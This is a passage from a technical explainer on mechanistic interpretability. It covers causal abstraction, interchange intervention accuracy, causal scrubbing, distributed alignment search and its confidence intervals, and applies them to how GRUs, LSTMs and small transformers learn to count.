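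The usual practice is to leave out network states that no input produces, although one could count this gap as a failure of the program. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues construct the map for an inner variable by running each input through both models and pairing the network's activations at the chosen location with the program's value. Other activations get no value, so the program makes no prediction about them.

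This construction alone can rule out a location. In the adding network, the second unit holds 6 for the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 2), but the program's partial sum is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. A map cannot send 6 to both 3 and 4, so the unit cannot stand for the partial sum.

Researchers often test a component by setting its activations to zero or to their average, rather than to values from a real state. The results are harder to interpret than they look. In the hand-built network, setting *h*₁ and *h*₂ to zero does not remove the information about the first pair, because the network encodes "same" as two zeros. Setting them to their average over all 16 inputs, 0.25 each, makes the two units equal, which should mean "same", but *s* becomes 0.5 and the rest of the network produces the answers it would give for "different".

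Each group's activations come from a real input, but after a swap there may be no single input that produces all of them together. This happens in the counting states where the responses outnumber the demonstration tokens.

### Measuring an approximate match

A single failed intervention is enough to break an exact transformation, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version with three ingredients:

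- a measure of how similar the two sides of the equation are after an intervention
- a probability distribution that determines how often each intervention comes up
- a statistic, such as the average, that turns the results into one number

Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which the similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, the distribution covers interchange interventions, and the statistic is the average. Ordinary agreement between network and program is the narrower case in which the base and source inputs are always the same.

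Each ingredient can change whether the program counts as matching the network. *Causal Abstraction* compares ordinary addition with a model that adds only multiples of 10. Rounding 17 and 25 down to 10 and 20 gives a sum of 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40, so the model is off by 10. How well the model does overall depends on the measure used. Across all pairs of last digits, its average error is 4.5, its worst error is 10, and it is exactly right for 55% of pairs.

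The distribution matters just as much, because a location that the network ignores passes whenever the two values are equal, as when the Demo Count swap replaced a 3 with a 3. For the first unit of the adding network, the values are equal in 6.7% of trials if base and source are random digits. In their BERT study, Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the matches they reported to include at least one swap that should change the answer.

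That study also measured partial success differently. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly, tested all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set in which swaps between any two members always gave the program's answer. Such a set supports an exact claim about some of the inputs, rather than the rough claim about all of them that an average supports. For almost every variable tested, the set was a substantial share of the examples for BERT and much smaller for an LSTM that had done badly at the task.

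When the match is approximate, one could also write the exceptions into the program and get a perfect score. Geiger and colleagues point out that this would give up a way of explaining the network's errors. Suppose a network treats one pair of different items as if they were the same and then gives the wrong answer. With the simple program, one can explain the error by saying that the network misrepresents that pair. A program with the exception built in fits better, but it can't explain the error this way because its rules count the answer as correct.

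### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether a swap changes the output in the predicted way. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a related test using swaps that should make no difference. The researcher states which parts of the network correspond to which steps of a proposed explanation. The method then replaces activations in every way that the explanation implies should not affect performance, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

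The procedure works backwards from the output. For each part that supposedly holds a variable, it picks a random input on which the variable has the same value and uses the part's activations from that input. It then repeats this with fresh inputs for the variables that feed into that one. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation get activations from a random input.

In the hand-built network, for example, the second pair of the base input 1, 1, 0, 1 differs, and the units for that pair hold 0 and 1. Scrubbing may replace these values with the 1 and 0 from an input that ends in 1, 0. The output remains 0.01, as it should. The adding network would fail under scrubbing. An explanation that places the partial sum in the first unit and the third number in the third unit treats the second unit as irrelevant. Scrubbing would fill the second unit from a random input, and the network would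 output that input's total.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On their scale, 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. An explanation of what three of the network's components compute, with a detailed account of how two of them do it, recovered 88%. A version that instead detailed the third component recovered 84%, and one with both accounts recovered 72%. More specific explanations permit more replacements and so have more chances to fail, so a higher score does not by itself identify the better explanation.

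They studied how a two-layer language model continues a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after A when "A B" has appeared earlier. Their first, simple explanation recovered 35%. It recovered 86% after they allowed information to travel by several additional routes.

Scrubbing tests only whether inputs that share a value are interchangeable, so it cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also pass an incomplete explanation. For example, some networks contain one part that applies a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the rule where it does not hold. If the explanation leaves out the suppressing part, scrubbing that part on data where the rule always helps can improve performance and hide the omission.

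One of the post's authors later commented that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. The author still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but doubted that anyone had explained a network very faithfully beyond toy examples. A reply reported better results on toy networks, including one trained on modular arithmetic, where the proposed explanation held up well.

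## Locating the program's variables inside the network

The matching condition assumes that each variable's location is known. The designer of a hand-built network knows these locations, but a researcher studying a trained network has to find them. In most of Grant and colleagues' counting networks, for example, the hidden state has 128 neurons, and the count may lie along any direction in that 128-dimensional space.

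*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turned the search into a training problem. Its method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the alignment map until swaps in the network have the effects that the program predicts. The network and the program stay unchanged.

### The procedure in order

On the counting task, Grant and colleagues proceed as follows.

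1. Choose the layer and step. In a GRU they take the recurrent hidden state, and in an LSTM they join its two state vectors into one. In a transformer they take the activations after the first layer, or the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. They draw the step at random from the demonstration and response tokens.
2. Choose the size of the subspace, which is the number of coordinates to swap. They usually try 16 and half of the hidden state, and keep the better result.
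3. Generate pairs of base and source inputs, 10,000 for training and another 1,000 for validation and testing.
4. Run the program on each pair with the variable swapped, and record the tokens it produces.
5. Train the alignment map so that the network produces the same tokens after the corresponding swap.
6. Measure the IIA on held-out pairs. A trial succeeds only if the network gets every response token and the end token right.

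The choice of layer can decide the result. In their DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the same-or-different task and tested the program that compares each pair of objects first. With 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspace they tried, the IIA was 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third, where guessing also gives 0.50. A search confined to the third layer would have rejected a program that fits the network perfectly two layers earlier. (These scores come from the best of three training runs and from the training pairs themselves, which is a more lenient test than step 6.)

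### The swap

Let *h*ᵇ be the hidden state in the base run and *h*ˢ the hidden state in the source run, each a vector of *d* numbers. DAS replaces the base state with

*h*′ = *Q*⁻¹((*I* − *D*)*Qh*ᵇ + *DQh*ˢ)

- *Q* is the alignment map, a *d* × *d* orthogonal matrix. It rotates the state, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles.
- *D* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate assigned to the variable and a 0 for every other coordinate.
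- *I* is the identity matrix, so *I* − *D* selects the coordinates that *D* leaves out.
- *Q*⁻¹ is the inverse of *Q*, which rotates the result back.

The experimenter rotates both states, swaps the variable's coordinates and rotates the mixture back, as in the earlier example with a 20-degree rotation. The network then continues from the resulting state, *h*′.

Suppose a network has only two neurons and follows the Up-Down program. It stores Count along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and Phase along (−1, 1)/√2, both at 45 degrees to the neurons. Phase is 0 during the demonstration and 1 during the response. The right alignment map is then

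*Q* = (1/√2) × [1, 1; −1, 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying the state by *Q* gives (Count, Phase). The base holds (2, 1), so it's in the response phase with 2 responses to go. The source holds (5, 0), so it has read 5 demonstration tokens and no trigger.

| State | First neuron | Second neuron | Count | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.71 | 2.12 | 2 | 1 |
| Source | 3.54 | 3.54 | 5 | 0 |
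| Base with the source's Count coordinate | 2.83 | 4.24 | 5 | 1 |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 3.54 | 2.12 | 4 | −1 |
| Base with the source's second neuron | 0.71 | 3.54 | 3 | 2 |
| Base with both of the source's neurons | 3.54 | 3.54 | 5 | 0 |

Swapping the Count coordinate changes both neurons and gives (5, 1), from which Up-Down produces 5 responses and stops. Swapping only the first neuron gives (4, −1). Neither run had a count of 4, and −1 is not a phase, so the program makes no prediction for this state. A researcher who tried only single neurons would conclude that the network has no Count variable, even though the Count coordinate matches that variable exactly.

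### Training the map

Nobody tells DAS that the angle is 45 degrees. It starts from an arbitrary *Q* and reduces a loss that depends only on the network's output. For *N* pairs on the counting task, the loss is

*L*(*Q*) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ log *p*(*y*ᵢⱼ)

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th response or end token that the program produces for pair *i* after the swap, and *p*(*y*ᵢⱼ) is the probability the network assigns to that token after starting from *h*′ and receiving the program's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum for its pair, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Gradient descent, which also trains the network, adjusts *Q* in small steps to lower the total. In the example, a swap along a direction halfway between the first neuron and the Count direction gives a Count of 4.9 and a Phase of −0.2. This is closer to (5, 1), but the Phase is still wrong.

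Grant and colleagues train a separate map for each variable, so high scores for Count and Phase don't show that the two subspaces fit side by side in one set of coordinates. DAS can also test this, by training one map for several variables and taking each variable's value from a different source.

A subspace can also appear to encode a variable when it encodes only the values from which the network computes that variable. In their DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues tested for this by training a second rotation inside the subspace they had found. In the same-or-different network, they could not extract the identity of the first object from the subspace for "the first pair is equal" (IIA about 0.51), so the network had stored the relation itself. They also ran the test on BERT, using sentence pairs that differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace for "the first word implies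 the second" reached an IIA of 1.00, but part of it encoded the identity of the first word with an IIA of 0.97 or more. They concluded that the subspace encoded the two words rather than the relation between them.

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) use almost the same loss, but they fix the location of each variable in advance and train the network's weights so that the network comes to follow the program. They call this interchange intervention training. Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. One hidden unit holds 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂, the other holds 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The network is right for all four inputs. But if the base is (0, 1) and the first unit's value comes from the source (1, 0), the units hold 0.45 and 0.5,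 which sum to 0.95, so the network outputs "false" where the program outputs "true". Six of the 32 possible swaps failed, for an IIA of 81.25%, and a single training update raised it to 100%. A high IIA after such training shows that the researchers succeeded in imposing the program, but it is no evidence about what the network would have learned from the task alone.

### What each kind of map assumes

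Replacing the whole hidden state assumes nothing about how the network separates its variables, which is why it could not tell Up-Down from Up-Up.

Swapping individual neurons assumes that each variable has its own neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives this assumption as the reason for using DAS instead. Relying on the assumption can lower IIA. On the same-or-different task, Geiger and colleagues' best groups of neighbouring neurons reached an IIA of 0.60, and the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73, compared with 1.00 for the rotation itself.

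A rotation lets a variable spread over many neurons, but it still requires the network to store variables along straight directions at right angles. For example, a network's first neuron might hold Count + Phase and its second Phase. A base with Count 2 and Phase 1 then has activations 3 and 1, and a source with Count 5 and Phase 0 has activations 5 and 0. Changing only the base's Count to 5 requires activations 6 and 1, which no rotation achieves. The best option is to swap the first neuron alone, but this gives 5 and 1, which encodes a Count of 4.

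A general invertible linear map removes the requirement of right angles. In this example, it subtracts the second neuron from the first to recover Count, swaps Count, and adds Phase back. Grant and colleagues use maps of the form *X*(*h* + *b*), where *X* is an invertible matrix and *b* is a vector that shifts the state. The extra freedom makes a match less informative, because on some of their networks such maps fit both Up-Down and Up-Up. Non-linear maps allow even more freedom, and without limits on them almost any program can pass.

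A network may also fail every test even though it has the variable. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, point out that a rotation can miss a variable stored in a highly non-linear way, and that researchers can test only the programs they think of. The search can also settle on a poor map when a better one exists, so Wu and colleagues run each search three times and report the best result.

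### Learning the size of the subspace

With DAS, the researcher has to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. Trying every possible number for a state with 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 training runs. Wu and colleagues' extension, Boundless DAS, learns this number along with the rotation.

It replaces the zeros and ones in *D* with weights between 0 and 1. If the variable's block of coordinates runs from boundary *a* to boundary *c*, coordinate *k* gets the weight

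*m*ₖ = σ((*k* − *a*)/β) × σ((*c* − *k*)/β)

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). During training, each coordinate of the new state is a mixture, with a share *m*ₖ from the source and 1 − *m*ₖ from the base. The boundaries can take any value, not just whole numbers, so gradient descent can move them gradually. The number β sets how sharp the edges are, and it shrinks as training goes on. With boundaries at 0 and 4, coordinate 3 has a weight of 0.70 and coordinate 5 a weight of 0.27 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, so the swap is an ordinary one again.

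Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights that follows written instructions. Its hidden state has 4,096 dimensions at each token, so the rotation has 16.8 million entries. Where the search succeeded, a variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions, and the IIA held steady as the subspace shrank. The method reduces the guesswork but doesn't eliminate it, because Wu and colleagues gave all variables in a program subspaces of equal size. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of learned weights. Training can take less computation if the researcher fixes the subspace size at *k*, since *Arithmetic in the Wild* learns only the *k* directions it will swap and not a full rotation.

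### Reading the score

An IIA of 0.8 can be excellent or worthless, depending on the highest and lowest scores one could expect.

The network's ordinary accuracy roughly limits a program's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because a program that is always right usually fails to match the network's mistakes. Grant and colleagues largely avoid this problem by testing only networks with more than 99% accuracy. Wu and colleagues could not, because Alpaca correctly judged whether a price lies between two bounds only 85% of the time. IIA can still exceed ordinary accuracy. A program that checks just the lower bound reached an IIA of 0.90 at its best location, which Wu and colleagues attribute to swaps that put the model in a better state than the one it had reached itself. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, a program that checks both bounds still reached 0.71.

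Repeating the swaps with a random rotation gives a floor. At one location in Alpaca, this lowered the two-bound program's IIA from 0.83 to 0.53. Two rival programs had a higher floor, about 0.60, because their swaps change the correct answer less often, and their best scores were around 0.72. The two-bound program therefore got 94% of the way from its floor to the ceiling, while the rivals got only about half of the way. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) accounts for the floor by reporting a learned subspace only by its margin above two controls, one of which is a random subspace.

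Researchers run the whole search on a network with random weights to measure how much DAS can achieve by training alone, which a random rotation does not show. Wu and colleagues scored up to 69% on such a network, barely above the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer. The score fell to zero when they varied the inputs and instructions. In their DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues found no gain in small random networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a larger layer contains more accidental structure that the search can use.

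The floor also depends on how many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, since an ignored location passes all of these. In the counting task, each phase contains half of the eligible tokens in every sequence, so the base and source are in the same phase in half of the trials, and an ignored location would score at least 0.5 on Phase. It could score as much as 0.75, because in another quarter of trials the swap returns the base to the demonstration phase. Only the tokens after the next trigger are scored in those trials, and Up-Down produces the same ones with or without the swap.

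When quantities are drawn evenly from 1 to 20, the base and source have the same Count value in only about 8% of trials. A score of 0.5 would therefore be substantial for Count but meaningless for Phase. One remedy is to report a separate score for the trials whose answer should change. If half of the trials pass automatically, an overall IIA of 0.94 means an IIA of 0.88 on the rest.

### Sampling error

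Researchers almost never test every possible pair, so a measured IIA is an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how to put an interval around this estimate. This first requires stating the measure and the distribution behind the score, as with any approximate match.

If the researcher fixes the number of trials *n* in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies within

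√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the true value. For 1,000 trials and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 0.043, so a measured 0.87 means somewhere between 0.83 and 0.91. Getting within 0.01 takes about 18,400 trials.

The guarantee fails if the researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The simplest kind divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. At 1,000 trials, this widens the interval from ±0.043 to ±0.095.

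A second kind of interval is much narrower when the results vary little. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money for each candidate value of the IIA and bets on every trial that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is the true value, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method discards every candidate against which the gambler reaches 20, and the remaining candidates form the interval. In Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials to establish a high score. In 500 repeated runs per setting, some of which he stopped early on purpose, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed.

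The main experiment used a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its second hidden layer has 512 units, and four methods simplified the network by keeping only some of those units. The simplified network takes the place of the program, and each trial swaps each retained unit with probability *p*. With *p* at 0.1, the best version with 256 retained units agreed with the original in 99.0% of trials, and 64 trials were enough to certify at least 90% agreement (the simpler sequence needed 1,141). Raising *p* to 0.5 changed only the distribution of interventions, but the same version then agreed in only 68.9% of trials, and no simplified network in the comparison reached 90%.

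Asiaee also evaluated sets of attention heads, the separate units of a transformer's attention mechanism, in the language model GPT-2 Small. He ran the model on an altered sentence, restored the original activations of the heads in a set, and measured what share of the model's normal behaviour returned. Sets of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%. For the 13-head set, the betting method needed 357 trials to certify a recovery of at least 95%, while 2,000 trials were too few for the simpler sequence.

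The method also lets a researcher focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that the average still applies to the original distribution. This roughly doubled the number of trials needed to certify the best digit network. Even showing that a poor simplification was poor took more trials, with a median of 118 compared with 88 under ordinary sampling.

Choosing the best of many locations also introduces error, because some will score high by chance. If a researcher tests 20 layers with 100 trials each and the true IIA is 0.5 in all of them, the best layer will typically score about 0.59. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of locations. For 20 locations with 1,000 trials each, this widens the fixed-sample interval from ±0.043 to ±0.058. Measuring the chosen location again on fresh pairs also works.

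As Asiaee acknowledges, none of these intervals accounts for a badly chosen program or score. They also apply to one trained network and one alignment map, so a narrow interval doesn't show how much the IIA would change if the researcher retrained either.

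## A full test: which counting program do trained networks follow?

Psychologists have used a version of the counting task to test people whose language has no exact number words. A person can lay out as many objects as they were shown without being able to name the quantity. Grant and colleagues gave neural networks a similar task. They trained the networks only to predict the next token, using data in which no token stands for a number.

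### The networks and the task variants

The study covers GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers. Each recurrent network has a single recurrent cell, followed by a small feedforward network that predicts the next token. The main transformers have two layers with one attention head each. The task comes in three variants, which differ only in their tokens:

- In the Multi-Object variant, each demonstration token is one of three kinds, chosen at random, and the response token is a fourth kind.
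- In the Single-Object variant, there is one kind of demonstration token and a different response token.
- In the Same-Object variant, the same token serves for both demonstration and response.

Grant and colleagues trained five networks per condition, each from different random starting weights. For training, they drew quantities evenly from 1 to 20, leaving out 4, 9, 14 and 17. They then tested each network on 15 sequences of every quantity, including those four. Because the omitted numbers all lie inside the training range, this tests whether a network can fill gaps but not whether it can count past 20.

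### Recurrent networks with separate response tokens

On the Multi-Object variant, GRUs and LSTMs both fit Up-Down better than Up-Up when the alignment map was a rotation, with higher IIAs for Count and Phase than for Demo Count and Resp Count. The lower scores for Demo Count and Resp Count matter most, because a network that follows Up-Up would also pass the Count test. Grant and colleagues take the result as proof that a network can develop a number-like variable without number symbols or built-in counting principles.

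They also looked at how such variables spread over neurons. If Count and Phase get one coordinate each, one can write the hidden state as a sum:

*h* = *z*_count *u*_count + *z*_phase *u*_phase + *c*

Here *z*_count and *z*_phase are the two coordinates, *u*_count and *u*_phase are the directions in which they move the hidden state, and *c* is everything else. In the 20-neuron LSTM, many neurons contributed to both directions. This helps explain why copying the two neurons that visibly tracked the count worked so badly (an IIA of 0.399). Copying them also moves some of the Phase information and leaves behind whatever part of Count the other 18 neurons hold. Swapping a single Phase coordinate, found with a general linear map, gave an IIA of 0.847. This is less impressive than the 0.826 for Count, because Phase has a much higher floor.

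GRUs of many widths solved the task, but the wider ones tended to fit Up-Down better. Grant and colleagues did not investigate why. They suggest that with more dimensions, any two variables are more likely to lie at right angles, as a rotation requires. The geometry supports this, because the cosine of the angle between two random directions (0 for a right angle) is typically about 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, which is 0.22 for 20 neurons and 0.09 for 128. Another possible reason is that the search can exploit more accidental structure in a larger hidden state, as Geiger and colleagues found in random networks.

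During training, accuracy and the IIA for Count began to rise from zero at about the same time and levelled off at about the same time. This fits the idea that networks prefer simple, shared solutions from early on. A lag in the IIA might have meant that the network first solved the task in some other way, perhaps with a separate solution for each quantity, and unified these later. An earlier workshop paper by Grant, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks That Count*, reported that number representations can keep changing after a network consistently solves the task. The two findings are compatible, because a network's IIA can stay level while the subspace that holds the count moves.

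### Graded variables

In Up-Down, replacing a Count of 3 with 18 is no harder than replacing it with 4, but the networks were less consistent. Grant and colleagues examined a 128-neuron GRU in detail, pairing base sequences of every quantity from 1 to 20 with source quantities spaced four apart. The IIA fell fairly smoothly as the numbers grew and as the difference between the old and new Count grew. They call such variables graded or symbol-like, meaning that the network behaves approximately as if it had the program's variable, and how good the approximation is depends on the value.

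One possible cause, which they mention but do not test, is that networks get less practice with large counts. A network passes through a count of 1 in every sequence but reaches 20 only in the longest. The swaps that train the alignment map are skewed even further toward small counts. When quantities are drawn uniformly and a step is then drawn uniformly within each sequence, about 15% of the sampled states have a Count of 1 and only about 0.1% have a Count of 20. The overall IIA therefore mostly reflects small counts. It is also unclear whether the network or the map causes the errors on large counts.

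The same doubt applies to the effect of distance. Suppose the network stores Count exactly, but the map captures only 95% of it, so a swap moves the count 95% of the way to its new value. Replacing 2 with 5 then gives 4.85, which is still closest to 5. Replacing 2 with 18 gives 17.2, which is closest to 17, so the network stops one response too early. A slightly inaccurate map would therefore produce errors that grow with distance even if the network's own count were precise, and these networks do count to 20 almost without error when there are no interventions.

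### One token for both phases

The Same-Object variant had a large effect on the GRUs, whose IIA for Count under a rotation was only 0.37. Grant and colleagues describe this as a poor fit for recurrent networks in general, but their LSTMs reached 0.958 on the same variant, also under a rotation. The shared token therefore doesn't prevent a network from storing Count in a form that we can recover with a rotation.

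Using a shared token changes what the network has to do. Separate tokens determine whether the count should go up or down, but with a shared token the network has to compute this from its hidden state, so each token's effect on the count depends on the phase. This may make it harder to change the count and the phase independently, though it would not explain why GRUs were affected and LSTMs were not.

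The plot that led Grant and colleagues to Increment-Up, their program with an adjustable step size, also came from a Same-Object GRU. The program's main variable, Progress, is how much of a fixed distance of 20 it has covered. Suppose the base has 4 demonstration tokens and 1 response, so its Progress is 5 and its step is 5. The source has 10 demonstration tokens and 5 responses, so its Progress is 10 and its step is 2. Putting the source's Progress into the base changes the base's Progress to 10 but leaves its step at 5, so the program stops after 2 more responses. Swapping Count instead predicts 5 more responses.

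Under a rotation, Progress reached an IIA of 58.1% on the Same-Object variant, which is too low for the program to be a good description. Grant and colleagues tested Increment-Up on only one network per variant, whereas the 0.37 for Count summarises results from several GRUs, so we can't tell from the two scores which program fits better under a rotation.

### Why linear maps fit two programs

When Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation with a general linear map, every score rose. The Same-Object GRUs exceeded 95% for both Up-Down and Up-Up. Even the Multi-Object GRUs, which had scored higher for Up-Down than for Up-Up under a rotation, reached about 92% for Up-Up.

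The likely explanation is the equation

Count = Demo Count − Resp Count

A linear map can compute any one of these quantities from the other two by addition or subtraction, but the hidden state must contain two of them. The count alone is not enough, because 3 − 1 and 7 − 5 both give 2, and no map can recover from that 2 whether there were 3 demonstration tokens or 7.

The state doesn't need to contain the two counts in the form that Up-Up describes. A network's first neuron could hold Count and determine when to stop, as in Up-Down, while its second neuron holds the number of demonstration tokens but has no effect after the trigger. The earlier base has 3 demonstration tokens and 1 response, and the earlier source has 7 and 2.

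1. The neurons hold (2, 3) in the base run and (5, 7) in the source run.
2. A linear map takes the second neuron as Demo Count and the second minus the first as Resp Count. This gives (3, 1) for the base and (7, 2) for the source.
3. Swapping Demo Count changes the base to (7, 1).
4. Reversing the map gives a first neuron of 7 − 1 = 6 and a second neuron of 7.

The network now produces 6 more responses, exactly as Up-Up predicts.

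| State | First neuron | Second neuron | Responses still to come | Up-Up's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Base with Demo Count swapped by the linear map | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Base with Resp Count swapped by the linear map | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with only the second neuron copied | 2 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The linear map reads Demo Count from the second neuron but changes both neurons, so a number that the network only stores comes to control the output. A rotation cannot do this because it reads and changes a variable along the same direction, and Demo Count can be read exactly only from the second neuron, which does not affect the network's output.

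In the linear map's coordinates, the network follows Up-Up's rules. Each response token adds 1 to Resp Count and leaves Demo Count unchanged, and the network stops when the two are equal. No further swap could show whether Up-Up or Up-Down is the right description, because the two differ only in how they re-express the same state. Choosing between them requires deciding which maps to allow.

Limiting each variable to one coordinate does not generally identify which program the networks follow either. With linear maps on the Multi-Object variant, LSTMs scored 0.924 for Count, 0.912 for Demo Count and 0.949 for Resp Count. The restriction affected the Same-Object GRUs more, whose Demo Count score was only 0.507.

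With linear maps, Increment-Up reached 72.2% and 89.4% on the two variants, below Up-Down on both. This may be because Progress equals 20 × Resp Count / Demo Count during the response, and a linear map can subtract one number from another but cannot divide by it. Even if a network encoded both counts perfectly, a linear map might have no exact way to change Progress. Grant and colleagues use the result as evidence that linear maps do not automatically produce high scores. The evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from one network per variant and 89.4% is not far below the 92% that Up-Up reached on the Multi-Object GRUs.

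### Transformers recompute the count

Grant and colleagues call a hidden state Markovian if it contains all the past information the network needs to continue, as a recurrent network's state must. They call a solution anti-Markovian if it goes back to the earlier tokens at every step instead of relying on a running state.

To find out which kind of solution their transformers use, they took a response token other than the last one in the base sequence and overwrote all its activations after the first layer with those from a response token in another sequence, the source. As in the earlier worked example, a network that keeps a running count should then continue with the source's number of remaining responses, while one that recomputes the count should continue with the base's.

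The two-layer transformers continued with the base's number in 96.4% of trials on the Multi-Object variant. The architecture rules out a common explanation for a swap having no effect, which is that the experimenters picked an unimportant location. Only attention moves information between positions, so the first layer's output is the first place where one token's activations can combine information from several tokens, and the second layer's attention is the last chance to pass it on. Any running count passed from one step to the next would therefore have to be in the activations that the experimenters replaced. The test also needs no learned map, so the choice between rotations and linear maps doesn't affect it.

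This result rules out Up-Down and Up-Up for these networks, but it does not show how they recompute the answer. They could sum +1 and −1 over the tokens, as Context Distributed does, or they could work out the answer from the tokens' positions. If the marker that begins every sequence is at position 0, then with 3 demonstration tokens the trigger is at position 4 and the end token belongs at position 8. The end token always belongs at twice the trigger's position, so a network that has access to positions doesn't need to sum anything.

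Grant and colleagues therefore compared transformers that use rotary positional encodings (RoPE), which give the attention mechanism information about position, with transformers that have no positional encodings (NoPE). They also trained transformers on sequences in which each token of the demonstration phase had a 20% chance of being a "void" token, which the network should not count. For example, two demonstration tokens might come with three void tokens. This moves the trigger to position 6 and the end token to position 9, so doubling the trigger's position no longer gives the end token's position. The whole-state test gave nearly the same result, 94.9%, for RoPE transformers on these sequences.

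They then used rotations to test the variable Count after the first layer and the variable Input Value in the token vectors before the first layer.

| Transformer | Variable | IIA, Multi-Object | IIA, Multi-Object with void tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | Input Value | 0.882 | 0.982 |
| NoPE | Count | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| RoPE | Input Value | 0.800 | 0.935 |
| RoPE | Count | 0.127 | 0.124 |

(The paper's own table labels the last column "Same-Object", which seems to be a mistake. No NoPE transformer reached the required 99% accuracy on that variant, and the accompanying figure compares the variants with and without void tokens.)

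The scores for Count are barely above 0.08, the share of trials in which the base and source have the same Count. The scores for Input Value are high, but their floor is also high, because the two tokens have the same type in about half of the trials, so swapping them should change nothing. If all of those trials pass, the RoPE score of 0.800 means the network followed the program in only about 60% of the remaining trials. With void tokens, the figure is about 87%.

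Grant and colleagues infer that transformers rely partly on positions when the task allows it. The NoPE transformers, which receive no positional encodings, also improved when void tokens were added, so something else may contribute. A good fit for Input Value does not by itself favour Context Distributed, because a network that keeps a running count also has to treat each demonstration token as +1. Grant and colleagues found some alignment with such a variable in GRUs. A good fit supports a sum over the input only together with the whole-state test.

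### How attention can do the sum

Attention gives each earlier token *i* a positive strength *sᵢ* and a vector *vᵢ*, called its value, and outputs the average of the values weighted by strength. Grant and colleagues worked through a one-layer NoPE transformer on the Single-Object variant, leaving out the beginning and trigger tokens. Without positional encodings, all demonstration tokens contribute the same amount, and so do all response tokens. After *n* demonstration tokens (D) and *r* response tokens (R), the output of attention at a response token is:

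(*n* *s*_D *v*_D + *r* *s*_R *v*_R) / (*n* *s*_D + *r* *s*_R)

If a response token's contribution *s*_R *v*_R is the negative of a demonstration token's, the top line becomes (*n* − *r*) *s*_D *v*_D. This is zero when the number of responses equals the number of demonstration tokens, which is when the network should stop. The two contributions then correspond to the +1 and −1 in Context Distributed.

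On this account, changing the sum inside the attention calculation should move the end token. Adding the contribution of one more response token should make the network stop one response earlier, and adding that of one more demonstration token should make it stop one response later. Grant and colleagues report that such changes moved the end token as intended with 100% accuracy in single-layer NoPE transformers. This is more direct evidence for the sum than the Input Value scores, because the intervention acts on the step where the network would have to do the adding.

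### Too few layers for a running count

Grant and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why their transformers could not have followed Up-Down or Up-Up step by step. Let *s*ₜ be the program's state after token *t*, and suppose that one can compute it only from the previous state and the current token:

*s*ₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

A transformer processes all the positions in a layer in parallel, and each layer can use only the previous layer's output. Before the first layer, only position 0 holds its state, *s*₀. The first layer can use *s*₀ to compute *s*₁ at position 1, but computing *s*₂ at position 2 requires *s*₁, which isn't available until the second layer. After *ℓ* layers, only positions 0 to *ℓ* hold their states, so a running state at position *t* requires at least *t* layers. The longest sequence in the task has 20 demonstration tokens, a trigger and 20 responses, which puts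 the last response at position 41, but a two-layer transformer can compute the running state only up to position 2.

The argument depends on the assumption that each state can be computed only from the one before it. This is true of a network that updates a count token by token, but not of counts in general, since the attention sum above computes *n* − *r* in a single layer without any earlier count. So the theorem rules out one way of computing a count, but the activations could still contain a count computed another way. The theorem also constrains a transformer less when it writes out its reasoning as text because, as Grant and colleagues note, the model can then store a running state in its output and read it back as input.

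### How far the evidence supports each program

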